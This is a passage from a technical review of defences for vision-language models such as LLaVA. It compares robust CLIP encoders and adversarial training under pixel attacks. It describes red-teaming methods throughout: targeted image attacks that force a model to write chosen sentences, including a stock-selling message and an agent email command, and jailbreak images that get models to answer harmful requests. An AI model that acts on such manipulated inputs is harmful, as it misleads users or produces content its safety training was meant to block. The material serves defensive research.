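The attacker in these tests has full access to the model, including the weights of the robust encoder. The attack sequence, outlined in the first section, runs APGD against each correct caption in turn and then attacks the remaining images again at higher precision. An image drops out once its CIDEr score falls below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k, both less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal score. The final attack uses the caption that led to the lowest score and starts from the perturbation found with that caption.

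On question-answering tasks, the attack uses the five most common human answers and stops when the model scores zero. It also tries to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word", which are nearly always wrong.

A weaker attack would have overstated the model's robustness. On 200 COCO images at 4/255, OpenFlamingo with FARE⁴ kept a caption score of 55.6 under an earlier attack that ran only once per image. The new attack sequence lowered the score to 21.7 and took 40 minutes on average instead of five hours.

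### How much performance survives

The table averages the CIDEr scores on COCO and Flickr30k and the accuracies on VQAv2 and TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photos. The attacks used 500 images per dataset.

| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
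| FARE² | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

FARE preserves most of LLaVA's performance on unaltered images, as its designers intended. Switching to FARE² lowers LLaVA's score by about 5 points, while TeCoA² lowers it by nearly 15. The switch also works with the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose COCO score falls from 119.1 to 111.9 with FARE² and to 99.4 with TeCoA², though the researchers did not attack that model.

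LLaVA with FARE⁴ still loses much of its performance under attack. At 4/255, it averages 26.3, about a third of what LLaVA scores with ordinary CLIP and no attack. Its COCO score falls from 102.4 to 40.9 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 68.3% to 30.5%. An attacker with full access can therefore push even a protected model below the 38.4% that LLaVA with ordinary CLIP kept on VQAv2 after VEAttack, which largely leaves the model to guess.

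### Forcing the model to write an exact sentence

An attacker may instead want the model to output a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six targets, including "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", a link to a website, and a command that would make an AI agent send an email. They attacked 25 images for each target with 10,000 steps of APGD, and counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact target.

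At 2/255, the attack made LLaVA produce the target every time with ordinary CLIP and never with any of the robust encoders. At 4/255, it succeeded in 5 of 150 attempts against TeCoA², in 3 against FARE², and in none against TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Success also depended on the number of steps, falling from 100% to 59% against ordinary CLIP at 2/255 when the attack ran for only 500 steps.

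These results look much better than the caption scores because the attacker's task is harder. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong caption, including whichever is easiest to reach. To force a specific ten-word sentence, an attack has to make each word the model's top choice in turn. The sentence is also unrelated to the photo, so the image features probably have to move a long way, and adversarial training limits how far they can move within the budget.

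A failed targeted attack can still make the model's answer wrong. In one example, the attacker altered a photo of a skier to make LLaVA write the sentence about stocks. LLaVA with FARE⁴ instead described a man standing in front of a computer screen. The test counts this as a success for the defence.

Targeted attacks succeed more easily when the target is close to the photo's real content. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), who introduced a later defence in *AdPO*, report that their encoder was especially vulnerable to such targets. For example, an attack changed "frisbee" to "plate" in an otherwise accurate caption. These errors may also be more dangerous, because a user is less likely to notice them.

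Protection against attacks that force the model to output an unrelated sentence also weakens at larger perturbations. Malik, Naseer and Khan repeated the targeted test with three sentences and 25 images in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). At 8/255, most attacks on LLaVA with FARE⁴ succeeded again.

### Attack images from another model

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested each model on adversarial COCO images computed on the other. When both models used ordinary CLIP, images computed on OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images computed on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. The two models have different language models and connectors, so this is direct evidence that a shared encoder lets attacks transfer between models.

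A robust encoder stopped the transfer. On the images from OpenFlamingo, LLaVA scored 115.9 with FARE² and 108.8 with FARE⁴. Both scores slightly exceed the clean scores, which cover the full dataset. However, this test used only ordinary CLIP as a surrogate, and *VEAttack* later showed that images computed on one robust encoder can seriously degrade a model that uses another.

### Hallucinations and natural changes

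The robust encoders make LLaVA worse at judging which objects are in a picture, even without an attack. Its average F1 score on POPE is 84.5 with CLIP, 80.8 with FARE², 76.3 with FARE⁴ and 72.2 with TeCoA⁴. Some of the errors are missed objects rather than hallucinations. In one example, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ answered that there were no people in a photo that clearly showed many.

Accuracy fell less on questions that need reasoning. On school science questions with pictures, it was 64.5% with CLIP and 62.3% with FARE⁴. These questions come with a written explanation of the relevant concept, which may make the picture less important.

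Resistance to small pixel changes also does not carry over to natural variation in images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on classification, segmentation and visual question answering under such variation, and robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Jailbreak images

A jailbreak image makes a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues used a 2023 attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that optimises one image to work with many requests. They computed a separate image for LLaVA with each encoder and paired it with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many of the 40 led to a harmful answer.

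| Budget | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

At the largest attack budget, a robust encoder reduced the number of harmful answers from 36 to 23. With this encoder, attacks at budgets up to 32/255, eight times the budget used in training, barely increased the number of harmful answers. But a robust encoder does not strengthen the language model's weak safety training, so LLaVA still answered about a third of the harmful requests without any attack.

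The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because jailbreak attacks are still improving. They used an existing attack without trying to strengthen it, whereas strengthening the caption attack had cut FARE⁴'s score by more than half.

### Sim-CLIP+

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, tested jailbreaks more widely. Their encoder, Sim-CLIP+, uses the same cosine loss and stop-gradient as Sim-CLIP, so the tests are the main addition. They compared it with FARE⁴ and JailGuard, an external defence that alters the input in several ways and checks how much the model's responses vary.

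The table gives results for LLaVA with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The rows for VisualAdv, the attack by Qi and colleagues, show the average share of outputs with toxic content, and the other rows show the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | CLIP | CLIP with JailGuard | FARE⁴ | Sim-CLIP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | 30.3% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 21.8% |
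| VisualAdv, 128/255 | 37.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% | 23.4% |
| Hades, violent requests | 96.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% |

Sim-CLIP+ beats FARE⁴ in every row, but some differences are small. The ImgJP test used only 25 requests, so the gap there is about one request.

Unlike the other attacks, Hades writes part of the harmful request into the picture as visible text. An encoder that correctly reads the picture passes that text on to the language model, so resistance to tiny pixel changes should not help much. The robust encoders may reduce the attack's success partly because they read text less well. FARE⁴ lowered LLaVA's clean TextVQA accuracy from 37.1% to 27.6%.

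The attack images also came from surrogate models: MiniGPT-4 for ImgJP and Hades, and a LLaVA with Llama 2 for VisualAdv. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how Sim-CLIP+ would fare against an attacker who computes images on Sim-CLIP+ itself. Hossain and Imteaj list "effectively obfuscating gradients" among the benefits of their training, but obfuscated gradients produce the kind of false robustness that Square Attack is meant to catch.

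### AdPO and preference optimisation

FARE trains an encoder on its own, whereas AdPO trains it inside a small vision-language model and takes into account how the language model responds to the encoder's output. AdPO draws on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on pairs of answers by making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

The small model combines CLIP's ViT-L/14 with a language model of only 450 million parameters, which keeps training affordable. One training step works as follows:

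1. Take an ImageNet photo without its label and attack it as FARE does.
2. Ask the model to describe both versions. The description of the unaltered photo becomes the preferred answer, and the description of the attacked photo becomes the rejected one.
3. Update only the encoder, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely for the unaltered photo and the rejected answer less likely for the attacked photo.
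4. In the same update, make the preferred answer more likely for the attacked photo too.

Let x be the photo, x′ its attacked version, and y and y′ the model's descriptions of the two. The loss for the third step is

$$L_{\mathrm{pref}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x')}{\pi_0(y'\mid x')}\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good description and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63 with the paper's β of 0.1.

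This loss only teaches the model to avoid one wrong description of an attacked photo, so the fourth step teaches it to produce the right one. That step gives more weight to words the model already assigns high probability, which Liu and colleagues (not the group behind LLaVA) do to limit overfitting.

After training the encoder, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) put it into LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had reported smaller gains in the first version of the paper, where the method did not weight the words. The table shows averages over the same four datasets as before.

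| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE² | 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| AdPO, 2025 version | 2/255 | 73.1 | 23.0 |
| AdPO, 2026 version | 2/255 | 75.1 | 32.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |
| AdPO, 2025 version | 4/255 | 68.7 | 28.6 |

By these figures, the 2026 encoder scores only about one point below CLIP on unaltered images and resists attacks better than encoders trained at twice the budget. It scores 83.7 on POPE, close to CLIP's 84.5. The targeted attack failed in all 100 attempts at 4/255.

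The size of AdPO's lead is doubtful for two reasons. The scores for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE are identical to those that Schlarmann and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. When Liu and colleagues describe their attack, they don't mention the final step at higher precision or the attempts to force a wrong answer, so AdPO may have been tested against a weaker attack than the other three.

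The other problem is that the 2026 paper may not isolate the effect of its new weighting. It reports 70.0% clean and 41.1% robust accuracy without the weighting, compared with 73.6% and 52.3% for the full method. The lower figures exactly match the 2025 results on VQAv2 for the encoder trained at 4/255. If they were taken from those results, the comparison mixes two training budgets.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

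Malik and colleagues retested these encoders at 8/255, twice the largest budget used to train them. They retrained FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ at 336 pixels to match LLaVA-1.5's normal encoder. The table compares a single APGD attack with a stronger sequence of attacks like the one Schlarmann and colleagues use. Caption scores are averages over two datasets, and question-answering accuracies over four.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, sequence | Questions, clean | Questions, sequence |
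|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |

FARE⁴'s caption score is two thirds lower under the stronger attack than under the single attack. Sim-CLIP⁴ does slightly worse than FARE⁴ throughout, which contradicts Hossain and Imteaj's finding that Sim-CLIP does better. Malik and colleagues also tested AdPO and found it better than FARE⁴ but similarly limited under the stronger attack.

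The need to stay compatible with CLIP may limit how robust a replacement encoder can be. An encoder that has to reproduce CLIP's features may have little freedom to find features that are harder to attack. Consistent with this, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (July 2026) reports gains over FARE at 8/255 of only 1.8 points in average caption score and 1.4 points in question accuracy. The alternative is to train the language model around a more robust encoder, which is less convenient than simply replacing the encoder.

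### Models that have fine-tuned their own encoder

A robust version of public CLIP does not fit a model whose developer has trained the encoder further, because the connector and language model have adapted to different features. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the developer can still use FARE by first finishing training of the whole model, then running FARE on its encoder with a frozen copy of that encoder as the target.

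Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They applied FARE and AdPO to Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, neither of which uses OpenAI's CLIP. With FARE, Qwen2.5-VL's COCO score fell from 124.3 to 118.5 on clean images and was 61.8 under attack. Its ability to read text suffered more, with clean TextVQA accuracy falling from 79.3% to 65.1%. AdPO kept both clean scores almost unchanged and reached 78.3 on COCO under attack. The results for InternVL3.5 were similar. Liu and colleagues don't state a budget for these attacks, so they are hard to compare with those on LLaVA.

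The order of training probably matters. In one experiment, Malik and colleagues started with a robust encoder and trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked images. Under the strong attack at 8/255, the average caption score was 43.5 when the encoder stayed frozen and 35.1 when training also updated it. Further training on ordinary images could plausibly reduce robustness even more, because it doesn't train the encoder to resist attacks. A developer who fine-tunes a public robust encoder would therefore have to test its robustness again, and perhaps restore it.

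One group can train a robust encoder for all the models that share frozen CLIP, and everyone else can download it. When models have their own encoders, someone with access to the weights has to repeat the training for each model. For closed commercial models, only the developer can do this.

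## Adversarial training at pre-training scale

FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO all take a finished CLIP encoder and train it briefly on attacked ImageNet photos. Training the encoder on attacked images from the start, using billions of examples from the web, takes more compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP this way in *Double Visual Defense*, then trained LLaVA on attacked images as well. Their most robust model keeps about three quarters of its COCO caption score under attack at 8/255, while LLaVA with FARE⁴ keeps less than a third. However, ΔCLIP cannot replace the original CLIP in models built for it, and few groups could afford to train it.

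### Making the attacks affordable

Attacking every image with ten PGD steps, as FARE does, is manageable for two passes through ImageNet but takes too much computation for billions of web images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with a method called AdvXL, which trains for a long time on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. Zeyu Wang led both this study and *Double Visual Defense*.

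Shrinking images from 224 × 224 pixels to 112 × 112 leaves a quarter of the patches, which cuts compute by about three quarters. In tests with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, using the smaller images in the long first phase lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding 75% of the patches at random saved as much compute but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%, probably because a shrunken image still shows the whole scene.

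Using one PGD step instead of three in the first phase halved that phase's compute and did not change robust accuracy. The short second phase matters much more, since robust accuracy was only 39.3% without it.

Most web images have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL uses CLIP's contrastive loss with a frozen text encoder. The largest AdvXL model has a billion parameters. It was trained on five billion samples from DataComp-1B, a public collection of about 1.3 billion image-caption pairs, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. Training took about 12 times as much compute as the earlier record, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the savings.

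### How ΔCLIP learns

ΔCLIP uses the same basic objective as AdvFLYP, CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images. But it starts from scratch rather than from OpenAI's CLIP, and trains on DataComp-1B in three stages:

| Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

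Half of the captions come from the web, and a model wrote the other half, which describe the images in more detail. The image encoder also learns to help generate captions, which improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments. The text encoder trains on unaltered data first, then stays frozen.

Training ΔCLIP took about four days on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips. The three stages come to about 7.3 billion passes at 224 pixels, counting one pass for each PGD step and one for each weight update, and adjusting for image size. That is about 260 times FARE's 28 million, but fewer than the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training. ΔCLIP's encoder is a ViT-H/14, which has about twice as many parameters as ViT-L/14, so the total compute is roughly that of the original CLIP. This estimate leaves out the earlier training of the text encoder.

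### Zero-shot accuracy

The table compares ΔCLIP with the 336-pixel CLIP encoder and the versions of TeCoA and FARE trained at 4/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack's two APGD attacks at 4/255. The last two columns are averages over nine datasets, including ones of cars, flowers, pets and textures.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
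|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP's advantage is largest on datasets unlike ImageNet. On car models, for example, its robust accuracy is 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE⁴. Wang and colleagues suggest that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet makes encoders overfit to it. The satellite images in EuroSAT are an exception, with ΔCLIP at 5.0% and FARE⁴ at 11.1%.

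The researchers report little or no loss of clean accuracy, but this comparison cannot establish that. ΔCLIP is twice the size of the CLIP encoder in the table and was trained on a different, larger dataset. An ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B might have much higher clean accuracy, but the study does not include one.

### Training LLaVA on attacked images

Wang and colleagues built two kinds of model with ΔCLIP. ΔLLaVA follows the usual LLaVA-1.5 training recipe. Δ²LLaVA adds attacks to the second stage, in which the model learns to answer questions and follow instructions. For an image x and the correct answer y, it solves

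$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{t}\log p_\phi\big(y_t\mid f(x+\delta),\,q,\,y_{<t}\big)$$

Here q is the instruction, y<sub>t</sub> is the next word of the answer and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the words before it. PGD makes the correct words less likely, and training makes them more likely again. Training also updates the encoder, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. The Δ²LLaVA⁴ version uses three PGD steps at 4/255, and the Δ²LLaVA⁸ version uses five at 8/255. Training Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

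The table gives caption scores (CIDEr) on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2, using the attack sequence that Schlarmann and colleagues designed.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
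| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Replacing FARE⁴ with ΔCLIP adds 46 points to the caption score at 8/255, and training LLaVA on attacked images adds at most another 5. That training matters more for question answering, where it adds 11 points at 8/255 but lowers the score on unaltered images by 5.

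Adversarial instruction tuning failed completely with ordinary CLIP. The language model cannot learn to answer correctly if the attack has removed most of the relevant information from the image features.

### Hallucinations

ΔCLIP also avoids most of the errors that TeCoA and FARE introduce when LLaVA judges which objects are in a picture. Average F1 scores on POPE were 85.9 with CLIP, 75.0 with TeCoA⁴, 77.8 with FARE⁴ and 84.8 with ΔCLIP (ΔLLaVA). Training on attacked images lowered the score slightly, to 84.2 for Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 83.0 for Δ²LLaVA⁸.

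Image size could explain some of this difference, but it is probably not the main reason. TeCoA and FARE used 224-pixel images while ΔCLIP used 336-pixel ones, and in one example the models with TeCoA and FARE missed two small traffic lights. But a 336-pixel FARE⁴ trained by Malik and colleagues still scored only 77.1, compared with 83.4 for an encoder trained adversarially on web data.

### Attack images that contain readable text

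Wang and colleagues also repeated the test in which an attacker tries to make LLaVA write an exact sentence, using six target sentences with ten images each. At 4/255, no attempt succeeded against any of the robust models. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65.0% of attempts against FARE⁴, 55.0% against ΔLLaVA, 26.7% against TeCoA⁴ and 3.3% against Δ²LLaVA⁸. A robust encoder alone therefore did not stop the attack at this budget, but training LLaVA itself on attacked images greatly reduced its success rate. However, Δ²LLaVA⁸'s average caption score still fell to 37.0, so many of its captions were probably wrong even when the attacker's sentence did not appear.

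Some of the images computed against Δ²LLaVA at 16/255 contain parts of the target sentence as visible lettering, although PGD searches only for pixel changes that make the target sentence more likely. Against ordinary CLIP, changes that look like noise are enough. Such noise has little effect on a robust encoder, and putting words in the picture is an effective way to make a model write them. A similar effect may explain why LLaVA with FARE⁴ described a "Sellwood sign" in one image when the target sentence began with "Sell your stocks".

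Visible lettering makes an attack easier for people to notice, but it also points to a limit of this defence. A useful vision-language model has to read text in images, so its encoder cannot ignore lettering. The researchers suggest training on images with misleading text but did not test this. Their evidence for the lettering is a small set of example images, and they give no count of how often it appears.

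### Building AdvXL encoders into LLaVA

Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with several robust image encoders to test how well each worked. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had been trained on web data and then on ImageNet, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H only on web data, and a ViT-B/16 adversarially on ImageNet alone.

Training LLaVA for every candidate would be expensive, so the researchers first used a cheaper test. They learned a matrix W that maps a robust encoder's output φ<sub>r</sub>(x) to the embedding φ<sub>c</sub>(x) that CLIP gives the same image, by minimising

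$$1-\cos\big(W\phi_r(x),\ \phi_c(x)\big)$$

This training changes only W. The mapped embeddings can then be compared with CLIP's text embeddings for zero-shot classification under attack. In *Robust-LLaVA*, an earlier version of this research from February 2025, the large AdvXL encoders kept 40% to 85% accuracy on six datasets under ten-step PGD at 1/255. Smaller encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

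The test correctly predicted that the ViT-B/16 would do badly in LLaVA. This is weak evidence that the test can rank encoders in general, because the ViT-B/16 was the only encoder that did poorly on the test and that the researchers then built into LLaVA.

The next table compares these encoders with CLIP and FARE⁴ under the strong attack sequence at 8/255. Caption scores are averages over two datasets, and question-answering accuracies are averages over four.

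| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE⁴ | ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | Web, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
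| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA trained on attacked images | Web | 88.8 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and language model on images attacked with three PGD steps at 4/255. As in *Double Visual Defense*, this helped question answering more than captioning. It also lowered scores on unaltered images more than the paper's main text implies, since the text gives a clean caption score of 92.1 but the paper's scores for the two datasets average 88.8.

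The same training failed again with ordinary CLIP. The caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strong attack stayed near zero.

The two studies' results differ on whether the encoder should keep learning at this stage. Updating it lowered robustness in Malik and colleagues' tests, but Δ²LLaVA improved when its encoder was updated at a low learning rate. The low rate may explain the difference, but neither study tested this directly.

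Large-scale training also helps with changes that are not adversarial. In *Robust-LLaVA*, going from the lightest to the heaviest artificial fog lowered the caption score by 57% with AdvXL-G and by 84% with FARE⁴. With ordinary CLIP, the score fell by only 14%.

### Data, model size or training method

Model size explains only a small part of the gain in LLaVA. AdvXLCLIP-L is a ViT-L/14, the same size as FARE⁴, but its caption score under attack is 41.6, compared with 13.0 for FARE⁴. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H reaches 44.2.

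Model size matters more when there is enough data. In AdvXL's ImageNet tests, replacing a ViT-L/16 with a ViT-H/14 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.2 points when both models trained on ImageNet alone and by 2.2 points when they also trained on a 13-million-image version of ImageNet-21K.

The same tests separate the variety of the data from the length of training, at least at a moderate scale. These results are for ViT-L/16:

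| Training data | Samples in the first phase | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 256 million | 54.7% |
| With ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 56.1% |
| With ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| With LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |

More varied images add 1.4 points with no extra training, and training for three times as long adds another 2.2. The last step changes both image variety and training length, so it doesn't show which matters more at web scale. Web data may not be essential for ImageNet classification. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack with the help of artificial images, slightly above AdvXL's record.

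Malik and colleagues conclude that training with both images and text is the critical factor. Their best evidence is that AdvXLCLIP-L beats the much larger AdvXL-G. But AdvXL-G also learned from captions before its final round of training on ImageNet classes, so the result suggests that this final round removes information that LLaVA needs. The only encoder in their LLaVA tests that never learned from captions was the ViT-B/16, which is also smaller and saw far less data. A fair test would need a large encoder trained adversarially on web-scale images without text.

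It is also unclear how much FARE is limited by having to stay close to CLIP, and how much by its short training. Neither study applied FARE's loss to billions of images. Malik and colleagues describe FARE as a plug-and-play method, so they may not have retrained LLaVA around it as they did for the AdvXL encoders. But the poor results for the ViT-B/16 show that retraining alone is not enough.

### The price of scale

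Wang and colleagues suggest that their models can directly replace ordinary CLIP and LLaVA in many cases. ΔCLIP can directly replace CLIP in a zero-shot classifier that also adopts ΔCLIP's text encoder, but not in an existing vision-language model, whose connector and language model learned to use CLIP's patch tokens. ΔCLIP's tokens are different and, in the ViT-H/14 version, have more dimensions. An image search company that switched to ΔCLIP would have to recompute the embedding of every stored image.

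The matrix W from the projection test does not solve this problem for LLaVA, because W maps only an encoder's summary of the image, and LLaVA uses the patch tokens. University groups can afford to retrain LLaVA-1.5, but retraining a large commercial model costs far more.

Keeping ordinary CLIP alongside a robust encoder does not work either, because the attacker only needs to disrupt the weaker encoder. *Robust-LLaVA* tested models with two encoders, using a single APGD attack at 4/255. Under this attack, LLaVA scored 93.2 on COCO with AdvXL-G alone, 64.8 with AdvXL-G and FARE⁴, and 18.1 with AdvXL-G and CLIP.

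Few groups have the computing power for adversarial pre-training. AdvXL's developers estimate that training at this scale takes thousands of chip-days, and they relied on donated computing from Google and the Center for AI Safety. However, only one group has to do the training if it shares the resulting weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) offer AdvXL's weights as a free download, and a ΔCLIP encoder is available under the name *delta clip l14 224*.

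A company that trains its own encoder anyway, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3, does not need to stay compatible with CLIP. Adversarial training with two to four PGD steps, as in ΔCLIP, would multiply the encoder's training compute by about three to five, before any savings from using smaller images.

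## Adversarial prompt tuning with frozen encoders

Adversarial prompt tuning takes far less compute than adversarial pre-training, which updates every weight in an encoder and takes thousands of chip-days. Prompt tuning freezes both of CLIP's encoders and learns only a few input vectors, such as a replacement for the words "a photo of a" in front of each class name. This makes the classifier more robust, but mainly for the classes used in training. A learned text prompt also doesn't help LLaVA and similar models, because they don't use CLIP's text encoder.

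### How AdvPT learns a prompt

CLIP's text encoder receives a sentence as a row of word vectors, each with 512 numbers in the smaller versions of CLIP. Prompt tuning replaces some of these with vectors that can take any values, so they need not correspond to real words. Researchers first used this to raise CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, used it for robustness. Their method, AdvPT, works as follows:

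1. Attack every training image once, with ten PGD steps at 8/255. The attack pushes the image's embedding away from its original value and uses no text.
2. Run the attacked images through the image encoder and store their embeddings. Training does not need the image encoder after this.
3. Put 32 learnable vectors in front of each class name and run the result through the frozen text encoder, which gives one text embedding per class.
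4. Compare a batch of stored embeddings with the text embeddings and compute the classification loss.
5. Send the gradient back through the text encoder, update only the 32 vectors, and repeat from step 3.

If V stands for the 32 vectors, c<sub>k</sub> for the name of class k and e′<sub>i</sub> for the stored embedding of attacked image i, training solves

$$\min_{V}\ -\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{\cos(e'_i,\,g(V,c_{y_i}))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(e'_i,\,g(V,c_k))/\tau}}$$

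AdvPT uses the same loss as TeCoA, but it trains the text prompt to match fixed image embeddings instead of training the image encoder to match fixed text embeddings.

The 32 vectors contain 16,384 numbers (32 × 512). Full fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16 image encoder changes about 86 million, roughly 5,000 times as many. AdvPT also attacks each image only once, whereas ordinary adversarial training attacks it again in every epoch. On a dataset of pet photos, AdvPT took less than a tenth of the time.

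### An attacker who does not know the prompt

AdvPT starts from ordinary CLIP. Under a 40-step PGD attack at 16/255, it raised the average accuracy of ViT-B/16 over eight datasets from 13.6% to 37.0%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 66.8% to 77.0%, because AdvPT trains the prompt on labelled images from each dataset instead of using hand-written sentences. The labelled data alone does not explain the robustness, since a linear classifier trained on unaltered images from seven of these datasets kept at most 13.8% accuracy on any of them under the same attack.

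Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both encoders but not the learned prompt. Their PGD attack does not use text and is the same kind that produced the training images, so AdvPT may have learned where this attack tends to send embeddings. The attack was also fragile. Randomly rescaling the image restored ordinary CLIP's accuracy to 53.3% on ImageNet, compared with 19.9% for AdvPT. AutoAttack cut ordinary CLIP's accuracy to zero on every dataset and left AdvPT's between 3% and 30%, depending on the dataset and encoder.

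An attack is stronger when the attacker knows the classifier's prompt. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tried six prompts, four written by hand and two made of random letters or digits. They used each prompt both to classify images and to compute attacks. The attack was almost always strongest when it used the same prompt as the classifier. When the attack used the random letters instead, the classifier's accuracy was up to 3.3 points higher.

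In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later tested AdvPT against an attacker who knows the learned prompt, using an encoder that TeCoA had already made robust and a budget of 4/255. AdvPT's accuracy under PGD averaged 15.3% over 11 datasets, compared with 10.4% for hand-written prompts. AdvPT still helped, but much less than the original results suggest.

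### What a text prompt can and cannot change

With text embeddings t<sub>a</sub> and t<sub>b</sub> scaled to length 1, CLIP prefers class a to class b when

$$f(x)\cdot(t_a-t_b)>0$$

The boundary between the two classes is the set of image embeddings for which this product is zero. A text prompt changes t<sub>a</sub> and t<sub>b</sub>, which moves the boundary, but it does not affect f(x) or how far an attacker can push f(x).

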